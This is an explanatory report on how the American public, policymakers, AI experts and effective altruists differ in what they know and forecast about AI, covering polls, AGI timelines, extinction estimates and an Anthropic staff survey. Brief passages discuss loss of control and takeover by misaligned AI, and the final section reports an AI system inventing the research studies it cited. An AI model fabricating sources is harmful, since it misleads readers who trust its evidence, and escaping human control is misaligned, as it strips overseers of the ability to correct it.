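# What the public and policymakers know about AI, and how it differs from what effective altruists believe

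## What does it mean to say that the public misperceives AI?

Public perception of artificial intelligence (AI) covers what people outside the field have heard about AI, understand of it, and hope or fear from it. In 2026 most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them. When Quinnipiac University asked in September how concerned people were that future AI systems might threaten human survival, 73 percent chose "somewhat" or "very", Roser (2026) reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. Many legislators, however, know little about such dangers, according to ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies parliaments to prevent the building of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Its founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Epoch Times, for *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, that most lawmakers had still not heard of superintelligence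 or its dangers. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Miotti (2026) describes frequent meetings with legislators for whom those dangers were entirely new.

Both reports can be true. People can worry about a danger an interviewer has just named without having heard of it before, whereas ControlAI's staff find out what legislators knew before the meeting. ControlAI's account also needs some discounting, because the group campaigns on the issue and meets only legislators who accept its invitations. The situation has also changed since then. By September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, dozens of members of Congress from both parties were promoting proposals to regulate AI models.

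This report compares four groups. The general public is the easiest to study, because pollsters survey thousands of people every month, mostly in the United States and Britain. Policymakers (legislators, their staff, and officials) rarely answer surveys, so much of the evidence about them comes from advocates who have met with them. AI experts are people who research or build the technology, and they disagree among themselves. The effective altruism (EA) community consists of people and organisations that try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and many of them rank risk from advanced AI among their top priorities.

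The EA community formed around 2010, at first largely to direct money to the world's poorest people. Some members argued that preventing human extinction would do even more good, because so many people might live in the future, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) convinced many of them that AI could cause extinction. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the community, then funded much of the early research on this risk. Some EAs are AI researchers, and a few legislators follow the field closely, so "insiders" is a convenient word for everyone who follows AI closely through work or community, whether or not they have ties to EA.

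### What the warnings are about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Definitions vary, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend a good deal on which one the forecaster uses. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, defined it more strictly in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, as systems "better than the best humans at everything" that are also faster and cheaper (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

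Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It differs from misuse, in which the system obeys a person who directs it to do harm. Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all or nearly all people. Loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, but people might lose control of AI and survive, and a terrorist might use an obedient AI to design a lethal pathogen. A legislator who worries about AI and bioweapons may therefore never have thought about loss of control.

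The best-known public warning about extinction from AI is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023), which says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center, a San Francisco non-profit, wanted to make it easier to voice such concerns and to create common knowledge of how many experts shared them. The signatories included the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed, as did Bill Gates, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu and several professors at Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign. According to the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's staff confirmed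 signatures by email or personal contact.

People with very different views could sign the sentence because it is short and gives no probability or date, does not describe how extinction would come about, and proposes no law. A signatory might put the risk at one percent or at fifty. So the statement is strong evidence that leading scientists and company heads take the possibility seriously, but weak evidence of how likely they think it is. The press release also cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans already believed that AI threatened humanity's future, so worry was widespread before the statement, at least when people were asked directly.

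### Five things that "knowing about AI" can mean

Much of the confusion about public opinion comes from treating five different things as one.

Awareness is having heard of something, whether or not one understands or believes it. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 96 percent of American adults had heard or read at least a little about AI, and 48 percent had heard a lot, up from 26 percent in 2022. These figures measure awareness of AI in general, so someone who has heard a lot about AI may still never have heard of "superintelligence".

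Understanding AI means having a roughly correct idea of how it works and what it can do. To measure this, pollsters need to ask questions with right and wrong answers, not how much people have heard about AI. Advocates can also observe it in conversation. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), Leticia García Martínez, who briefs British parliamentarians for ControlAI, estimates that 80 to 85 percent of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of a chatbot. This is one person's impression of the people who agreed to meet her, though she had little reason to understate their knowledge.

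Prompted concern is the worry people report when asked about a specific risk. Salience is how readily people think of an issue, and how high they rank it, without being prompted. Support for a policy differs from both, since people can fear a technology and still not want the government to restrict it.

Denise, an invented survey respondent, runs the office of a plumbing firm in Ohio. When asked how much she has heard about AI, she says "a lot", because it is on the news most evenings and her son complains about it. She uses a chatbot to answer customers' emails and assumes that programmers wrote its replies in advance. In fact, developers train such systems on huge amounts of text, and cannot simply inspect the result to learn why it behaves as it does. When an interviewer asks whether AI might threaten human survival, she thinks of a film, then of an engineer who resigned in protest, and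 says she is somewhat concerned. When another interviewer asks her to name the country's most important problem, she says prices, and then the government. A third asks whether companies should need a licence to build very powerful AI. She has never thought about it, but it sounds sensible, so she says yes.

Denise scores high on awareness, fairly high on prompted concern, and low on understanding and salience. Her answer on policy might change the first time she talks to someone who disagrees. A campaigner who counted her among the worried majority would be right, and so would a senator's aide who reported that AI won't decide her vote.

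People can also know about a warning and dismiss it. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz report that when a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any". He added that his concern was failing to win the AI race. He had already heard the warning, so telling him about it would not change his view.

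### How surveys measure these things

Poll results depend first on who answers. In a probability sample, the pollster chooses people at random, by dialling random telephone numbers or by writing to random addresses and inviting the residents to join a panel. Opt-in panels take anyone who signs up, usually for small rewards. Pollsters then weight either kind of sample so that its mix of ages, races and education matches the country's, but weighting cannot correct for people who click through without reading. Roser left opt-in polls out of his comparison and gives an example of the problem. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, against 3 percent when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel. Careless answers distort results most for beliefs that few people hold, because a small number of them can multiply the total several times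 over.

Some opt-in polls have value. The polling firm YouGov recruits its panel this way, but it selects and weights its samples with care. Its September 2026 survey for CBS News had 2,051 respondents and a stated margin of error of 2.5 points, which covers only random sampling error. Gallup (2026) warns in its releases that question wording can also introduce error or bias.

The answers a poll offers matter about as much as the wording of its question. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle option, equally both. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 42 percent called AI good for society in an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll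 that October. The 9 and 42 percent figures aren't comparable, because the questions differ in subject and many people who would have chosen Pew's middle option had to pick a side in the later poll. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in both polls, as they did in all five surveys that Roser compared, and this agreement is better evidence of public opinion than any single percentage.

The extinction questions show the same effect. The ABC poll found that 33 percent saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI, while Quinnipiac found that 73 percent were concerned about it. These results are compatible. A person who puts the chance at three percent may be very concerned, as she would be about the same chance of her house burning down, and still not call the risk high. Roser reasonably infers from the Quinnipiac result that most Americans believe there is a risk, but the question asked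 only about concern.

A "not sure" option lets people avoid guessing. When Pew asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs over the next 20 years, 14 percent chose it. Without that option, some of them would have skipped the question and others would have picked a forecast they did not hold.

The usual test of salience is an open-ended question, which gives respondents no list of answers to choose from. Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In the September 2026 column of Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership and 13 percent the cost of living. One percent gave an answer that Gallup classified as the advancement of computers and technology, and in several earlier months of the year the figure was below half a percent. This probably understates concern about AI a little, because someone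 who says "jobs" may be thinking of AI, and the word "today" discourages answers about the next decade. But no plausible correction would bring the figure near 73 percent.

### Opinions that did not exist before the question

Some people answer survey questions on the spot, without having had an opinion before they were asked. The political scientist Philip Converse called these answers non-attitudes in the 1960s, after he noticed that many Americans changed their answers to the same policy questions from one interview to the next, almost as if at random.

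For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third offered an opinion. When interviewers first asked whether respondents had an opinion on the matter, the share fell to roughly one in ten or lower. The Washington Post asked about the same fictional act in 1995, and 43 percent gave a view. When its interviewers added that President Clinton wanted the act repealed, the answers of Democrats and Republicans diverged.

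These respondents were not answering at random. When they didn't recognise a name, they seem to have relied on something familiar, such as their trust in government or their party. Some answers to polls about AI may be formed the same way. The general unease about AI is unlikely to be a non-attitude, because it appears under many wordings and because the share of Americans more concerned than excited rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2026. Opinions on international limits to computing power are more likely to be non-attitudes. Denise's view on licences may reflect how she feels about large companies and how she would lean after hearing one sentence about the idea, but it is a poor guide to what she would think after a month of advertisements against it.

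People's answers to policy questions can also look inconsistent because each answer shows only part of what they think. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but very few want AI stopped altogether. Most also think the United States must develop AI faster than China does, and many expect it to lead to medical discoveries. Worry about AI therefore does not imply support for a ban.

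### Which beliefs can be mistaken

To misperceive something is to get a fact wrong, and only some of the beliefs at issue concern facts. Kokotajlo's testimony to senators contains both kinds of belief. He said that AI systems already write almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a claim about the present, and a person who thinks programmers still type most of that code is mistaken. He also guessed that there was about a 50 percent chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. Someone who puts the chance at 5 percent has made a different forecast. Others can criticise that forecast for ignoring evidence or for contradicting the person's other beliefs, but nobody can show that it is wrong until the date arrives, and hardly even then, because it is a probability.

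Value judgements are even harder to call errors. Two people might agree on what AI can do and on the odds of disaster, but disagree about how much medical progress they would give up to reduce those odds. Better information will not settle that disagreement.

However, people easily mistake facts about what others have said for opinion. The risk that AI causes human extinction is a matter of forecast and argument, so somebody who puts it at zero has made no factual error. But somebody who thinks that no leading AI scientist takes the risk seriously has made one, because what scientists have said is a matter of record, as is whether Sam Altman signed a statement about the risk. What the law requires and what governments have proposed are also matters of record. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026) cites an American advocate who met at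 least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws do not cover AI developers.

Advocates do not always distinguish factual errors about AI from disagreements about its future. In *The current bottleneck is political will*, Segerie (2026) lists ideas that he wants policymakers to hear and that he says are almost absent from the rooms where they make AI policy. He runs a French think tank that does this kind of advocacy and tells readers to discount his claims accordingly. One idea is that the companies cannot robustly control superintelligence and do not claim to. At least the second half is easy to check against what the companies have published, and a minister who assumes that their engineers have the problem under control has misread the public record. Another idea is that superintelligence is near. A minister who has read all the companies'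 warnings and still expects superintelligence to be decades away disagrees with Segerie about the future.

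## What do effective altruists believe about AI, and how do AI experts differ from them?

Segerie thinks superintelligence is near, and so do many EAs who work on AI. The EA community as a whole is more divided, and many of its members care most about global poverty or animal welfare. The best evidence on the whole community comes from the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, about 1,850 people rated the community's causes on a five-point scale from "not any resources" to "top priority". AI risks came out level with global health and poverty. About 70 percent of respondents put each of the two in one of the top two categories, and 35 percent made AI risks a top priority, compared with 30 percent for global health. In 2015, global health was clearly ahead.

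More engaged effective altruists care more about AI. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9 percent of the community's resources to "longtermist" causes, which aim to protect the long-run future, including from global catastrophes, and 29.6 percent to causes that help people alive now. Less engaged respondents gave 29.7 percent to longtermist causes and 45.8 percent to causes that help people alive now. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that engagement predicted priorities far better than demographic traits did. People who judge the community by its organisations' staff will therefore overestimate how much its members as a whole care about AI.

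EAs in the survey who gave AI a high priority were more likely to reject the idea that the community should defer to mainstream experts on most topics. They were also more comfortable supporting projects that have a low chance of a very large effect. Some may therefore rank AI first because the stakes are so high, even though they put the odds of disaster at a few percent.

Nobody knows how well these respondents represent the community, because no list of EAs exists to check them against. *Please take the EA Survey 2024* invited anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or engaged with it even loosely. Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged people are less likely to answer. Since those people give AI lower priority, the share of all EAs who make it a top priority is probably below 35 percent. The number of respondents also fell by about 40 percent between 2022 and 2024,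 so some of the apparent change in opinion may reflect who stopped answering.

### Forecasts from the people who worry most

Evidence on when EAs expect AGI, and how likely they think disaster is, comes from much smaller groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security for leaders in work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for forecasts, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, with individual answers from 5 to 95 percent. The median year by which they gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving was 2033.

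The 25 percent covers both extinction and a future in which people survive but no longer control their fate. The question also did not mention AI, so the figure is not the chance that AI kills everyone. One respondent put extinction below 10 percent and thought most of the danger was disempowerment.

Critics on the EA Forum, the community's main discussion site, also objected to the sample. One wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and guessed that this circle accounted for about 30 percent of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far off seldom become AI safety leaders.

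Open polls on the forum around the end of 2025 gave similar dates, with a median of 2035 for AGI. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* says that EAs who work on AI were probably more likely to vote, which would mean the community as a whole expects AGI later than the poll suggests. The median voter put the chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life at 15 percent, but only 12 people answered that question.

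### Segerie's five beliefs

Segerie wrote his list for policymakers, but it is also a good guide to what many AI-focused EAs take for granted when they talk to one another. They believe that superintelligence is possible and that several companies are openly racing to build it. They also believe it is near, and can quote company leaders in support. Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Demis Hassabis said in August 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away.

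They also believe that developers cannot reliably control such a system. They think recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, would speed up progress and bring dangers such as engineered pandemics and large cyberattacks sooner. Finally, they believe that nobody else has these risks under control, even though the worst outcomes include the deaths of a large share of humanity.

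The argument for urgency needs most of these beliefs at once. A minister who accepts that superintelligence is possible and hard to control, but expects it in 2090, has good reason to fund research but little reason to negotiate a treaty this year. If she thinks superintelligence is near but controllable, she will worry about who controls it. If she believes the security services are already dealing with it, she may do nothing at all. EAs who accept all five beliefs can easily forget that a listener has to accept several separate claims before the conclusion follows.

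Even the leaders at the 2026 summit did not agree on all five. Some thought alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) might be solvable, and that developers had largely dealt with the worrying signs in current models. Others thought current models were already misaligned in ways that would be catastrophic in a more capable system. Seventy-three percent wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent dictatorship. The average answer leaned very slightly towards fewer resources for preventing takeover by misaligned AI, though attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more. Some who favoured fewer may have thought the problem important but already well funded compared with others.

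EAs also disagree about AI policy. In a forum poll with 39 votes, 13 percent thought nobody should ever build AGI, 26 percent wanted some kind of pause now, and 21 percent wanted a pause if AI reached a certain threshold. Another 31 percent preferred other regulation, and 5 percent wanted to speed up AI development at a safety-minded American company.

### EAs who think AGI is far off

A minority on the EA Forum rejects the claim that AGI is near. One commenter on *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* put the chance of AGI by 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000, and declined to name a median year because they had no idea how anyone could estimate one.

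Other dissenters cite AI researchers. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of AGI* draws on an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. They gave a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to do any task a human can do by 2047, and a 50 percent chance that it would be able to do any occupation by 2116. *80,000 Hours' Shrinking AGI timelines*, in which a careers organisation with roots in the EA community reviews expert forecasts, points out that occupations are just bundles of tasks. The writer cannot see why the second date should be so much later, and suggests that respondents may not have thought carefully.

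Two nearly equivalent questions in the survey produced dates 69 years apart, so both dates are weak evidence, whichever side cites them. The survey is also three years old, and every group of forecasters that 80,000 Hours reviewed has shortened its estimates in recent years. Dissenters also cite a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. That result concerns one route to AGI, and it also predates much of the recent progress.

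### Who counts as an AI expert

Effective altruists often point to eminent scientists who share their fears about AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. But most AI researchers have no tie to the community, and as a group they are more hopeful about AI. Pew Research Center surveyed AI experts in 2024, choosing them from authors and presenters at AI conferences. Fifty-six percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. These experts know more about AI than most people, but their careers also give them more reason to view it favorably.

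Newer figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. Its more than 300 experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The institute also asks the same questions of 60 "superforecasters", who have done unusually well in past forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Some of the policy researchers work for groups with roots in the EA community, so the panel partly overlaps with that community.

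In April and May 2026, 57.5 percent of LEAP's experts and 42.0 percent of its public expected AI to have a positive effect over 20 years, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The gap is much narrower than Pew's, but this is poor evidence that the public has become more positive about AI. LEAP's public consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier studies, whom the institute weights to match the population, whereas Pew recruits at random. About two-thirds of both LEAP's experts and its public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

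LEAP's experts think an AI catastrophe is much less likely than the EA leaders do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2 percent if AI progress is slow, and 10 percent if progress is rapid enough for AI to match the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The experts also expect rapid progress to bring great benefits, including a ten-year rise in life expectancy, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

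Other experts are more pessimistic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The 272 participants judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5 percent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. They rated the risks one at a time, and "catastrophic" may cover much smaller disasters than LEAP's, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they make it hard to speak of a single expert view.

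### The dispute over LEAP's 2030 scenarios

EAs also argue about what the experts have forecast. In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, the institute described three scenarios for AI by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a skilled person eight hours. In the rapid one, it outcompetes any software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

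The panellists had answered a different question, however. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why a share of votes is not a probability. Take an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to choose it mistakenly if it does not. Her best estimate of the vote is then

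0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

although her own probability is still 23 percent. The same arithmetic works backwards. If every panellist had reasoned as she did, an average answer of 23 percent would mean that they gave rapid progress a chance of only about 4 percent. Many panellists probably skipped all this and simply gave their own probability, as one superforecaster admitted he had. Nobody can now separate the two kinds of answer, so the 23 percent tells us little about what experts believe.

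The institute corrected its wording but defended the design. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but researchers can count a panel's votes and so can score a forecast of them. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the report's main findings rested on several other pieces of evidence. titotal accepted both points and suggested asking for the plain probability first and the vote share afterwards.

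Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the problem, also objected that even the slow scenario seemed far too fast. It included household robots that load dishwashers, and Bouchard put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 well below 0.1 percent. A member of the institute's team replied that panellists only had to pick the best match, and that some had complained that the slow scenario had already arrived. Progress in software has since gone against Bouchard's view. By November 2026, the evaluation group METR was reporting that public models could complete some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time. It is still unclear whether the robots will arrive by the end of 2030.

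### Is the public closer to EAs or to experts?

LEAP's spring 2026 survey offers a better measure of expert timelines. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that it would happen by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Someone who held exactly these views would put the chance of AGI at 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. They would reach even odds in the late 2050s, more than 20 years later than the EA leaders.

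Different definitions of AGI explain some of this gap. LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a majority of experts to agree that AGI exists, which may take a while. But the EA leaders' definition requires AI that can replace people in more than 90 percent of all jobs, including manual ones, and several of them said this had made their forecasts later.

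In the table, a dash marks a question for which the group has no comparable figure.

| | EA leaders, 2026 | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | – | 57.5% (Forecasting Research Institute); 56% (Pew, 2024) | 42.0%; 17% |
| Chance of the worst outcomes by 2100 | 25% (extinction or permanent disempowerment) | 2% to 10% (AI kills over a tenth of humanity) | – |
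| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | – | 62% (Forecasting Research Institute) | 35% |
| Even odds of AGI | 2033 | 2050, if it comes this century | – |
| Even odds that AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | – | 2030 | 2037 |

The public seems closer than AI experts to EAs when pollsters ask how people feel about AI, but further from them when pollsters ask how likely a disaster is. Fewer members of the public than experts expect AI to do the country good, and most Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival. But the public in LEAP's survey gave a much lower chance than the experts did to a disaster that kills 50 people, which is far smaller than the disasters EA leaders have in mind. A person like Denise, the office manager, can be uneasy about AI and still doubt that it will be powerful enough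 to do that much damage, whereas EAs fear AI because they expect it to become extremely capable.

The public's AI timelines are further from effective altruists' than the experts' are. The only available comparison is indirect, because LEAP's published results don't include the public's forecast for AGI, but the public's median date for AI managing eight-hour software tasks was seven years later than the experts'. The gap was smaller for the end of 2026, when all three LEAP groups expected AI to manage tasks of three to four hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes while the survey was still open.

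## What does the public think AI can do, now and in the coming years?

The public expects slower AI progress than experts do. This might be because people underrate what AI can already do, or because they know roughly what it can do but expect less progress from here. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a report written for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares how American adults and Anthropic's staff answered mostly the same questions about AI now and in the future. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, but staff expected far more of it by 2030.

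### How Anthropic compared the public with its staff

Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults between 11 and 23 August 2026. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its employees, from every department, between 9 and 12 August. Both surveys listed eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional. Respondents judged only what would be technically possible, regardless of whether employers would use AI for the task. The surveys also asked respondents how much of their own work AI could do and how much time it saved them.

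The fullest press account of the results is TecnoAndroid's Italian article *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would | about 25% | about 25% |
| AI will be able to do this by 2027 | 38% | about 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
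| Average share of their own work that AI could do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | over half |
| AI already cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% (workers who use AI) | 59% |

Staff and the public give similar answers about what AI can do today, but staff say they get much more out of it (last row).

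The public's percentages exclude everyone who answered "don't know", between 12 and 21 percent of respondents depending on the question. Including them lowers the share of adults who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 from 39 percent to between 31 and 34 percent. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the report, adds that Morning Consult used an opt-in online panel. The sample therefore missed adults who don't use the internet, and according to the report, weighting may not correct for other differences.

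Morning Consult put the same questions to 7,613 adults in late September, and NDTV reported that the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen five points to 44 percent. Chance alone rarely produces a change that large in samples of this size, but it was the largest change in the survey.

Sacher and colleagues also turned each person's answers into a forecast of economic growth. They used five answers, about AI's future abilities, how widely firms will adopt it, how much it will do unaided, how much time it saves, and how hard it will be for displaced workers to find new jobs. They put these into an economic model Anthropic had published earlier. The median American's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4 percent in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1 percent. The economy grew by 2.2 percent last year. Few Americans would say, if asked directly, that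 they expect growth to more than double. The 5.4 percent depends on the model as well as on their answers, so it is poor evidence of what they believe about the economy.

### Agreement about the present is not accuracy

About a quarter of each group said that current AI can carry out a scientific study from design to publication. This agreement does not show whether AI can do so, because neither survey tested an AI system and both groups could be mistaken. People in the two groups may also have given the same answer for different reasons. For example, an engineer may say no after watching an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) ruin an experiment, while an office worker may say no because the idea seems far-fetched.

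The public's view of what AI can do now also depends on the wording of the question. In November and December 2025, YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans for a much larger survey, Anthropic's Public Record, which asked them to compare AI with people at 14 workplace tasks. About three-quarters rated AI at least as good as humans at research, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*, although most did not want it doing that task in their own job. In an office, "research" usually means finding and summarising information, which chatbots do quickly, so a person could rate AI highly at research and still doubt that it can run a laboratory study.

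### Why Anthropic's staff expect more

Access to better models is an obvious explanation for the gap between staff and the public. TecnoAndroid argues that access isn't enough to explain it, because if it were, the two groups would also disagree about what AI can do now, and they disagree mainly about how fast it will improve. This argument is only partly convincing, because employees have watched several generations of models from the inside. Someone who has seen an ability go from hopeless to routine within a year has reason to expect the next one to improve as quickly, even if they agree with the public about what AI can do today.

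Anthropic's staff also work with AI in ways few other people do. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that by August 2026 the AI agents directed by Anthropic's employees were working about six times as many hours as the employees, and 19 times as many in its research organisations. Salespeople and other non-programmers there now build their own software. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report that draws on Business Insider, mentions bigger budgets for AI tools and use of unreleased models. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, told Business Insider that the company was about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. If he is right, other workers will report similar time savings in 2028. They may not, though, because most firms have to fit AI into older systems and stricter rules than a young software company has.

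Jobs explain some of the difference too. A larger share of Americans than of Anthropic staff do manual or service work, and workers in the skilled trades, production and transport expected AI to take over the smallest share of their jobs. A roofer who thinks AI will do a tenth of his work by 2030 may agree with an Anthropic engineer about everything AI will be able to do. But Americans in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do only 33 percent of their own work by 2030, and the regular AI users among them expected 40 percent, compared with 75 percent for Anthropic staff. The gap between staff and all American workers is 47 points, and the gap between staff and technical workers who already use AI regularly is still 35 points.

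The two groups seem to reason similarly about the consequences. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Their conclusions seem to differ because they start from different beliefs about what AI will be able to do.

Anthropic also benefits from high expectations because its value depends on what investors think AI will do. Employees who own shares gain from optimism, and people who doubt that AI will change much are less likely to take a job there. The answers were probably sincere, since most staff who answered expected American unemployment to pass 12 percent in 2030, and a company would be unlikely to promote its product with that forecast. But agreement among colleagues is weak evidence that a forecast is right, even when it is sincere.

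These answers also shouldn't be taken as the views of effective altruists. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a trillion-dollar public company where effective altruists work alongside people who joined for other reasons, and which has fallen out with much of the safety movement that helped create it. Many AI-focused EAs would probably give similar answers about AI's abilities, since the EA leaders who met in February 2026 estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. But the survey measured expectations about abilities, work and the economy, so it doesn't show how many employees share EAs' fears about losing control of AI.

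### People who say AI never will

For each of the eight tasks, between 19 and 40 percent of Americans said that AI would never do it as well as a professional, compared with at most 2 percent of staff. "Never" is a much stronger answer than "not by 2030", because people who say it often think the work needs something that a machine cannot have, while someone who expects an ability to arrive in 2045 may bring that date forward as models improve. Some people who said "never" may also be wrong about what AI can do now, because the tasks included writing routine emails, which chatbots already do well.

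In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked whether AI could match people at various tasks without subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel things from one's own point of view, as people do when they see a colour or are in pain. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task for which most researchers thought so.

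A higher figure in these answers means that more people think a machine without feelings could not do the job, so the answers don't show that the public credits AI with more ability than researchers do. The public also gave a higher median estimate of the chance that AI will never feel anything, 25 percent compared with 10 percent among researchers. Someone who thinks that good therapy requires feeling, and that machines cannot feel, will reasonably conclude that AI will never be a good therapist, however well new models perform on tests.

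On one question, the public credited AI with more than researchers did. The public's median estimate of the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience was 5 percent, compared with 1 percent for researchers. The question was about feeling rather than skill, and the answers are more than two years old. Chatbots have become far more fluent since then.

### What people know about how chatbots work

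Surveys usually ask people how much they have heard about AI and seldom test what they know. In a 2025 poll by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, nearly half of respondents thought that ChatGPT looks up exact answers in a database. About a fifth thought that it follows a script of prewritten replies, which is what Denise, the invented office manager, assumes. A chatbot actually composes its answer piece by piece, predicting what should come next from patterns the model learned in training. Many chatbots can also search the web, so the database answer is partly true, and some respondents were probably guessing.

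People who wrongly believe that a chatbot only retrieves stored answers may expect both too much and too little of AI. If chatbots worked that way, their facts would be as reliable as the database, and users would have little reason to check them. Chatbots also couldn't produce anything that nobody had written down before, so a scientific discovery by AI would seem impossible. And their developers would know exactly what they could say, so the idea of losing control of them would seem far-fetched.

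*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of misplaced trust. The researchers asked 129 people to rate the logic of two texts on the same topic, one by an AI system and one by a person, without telling them which was which. About nine in ten correctly identified the AI text. Seventy gave the human text the higher score, 33 preferred the AI text and 26 scored them equally. Those who preferred the AI text praised its evidence and references to research, but the AI had invented the studies it cited.

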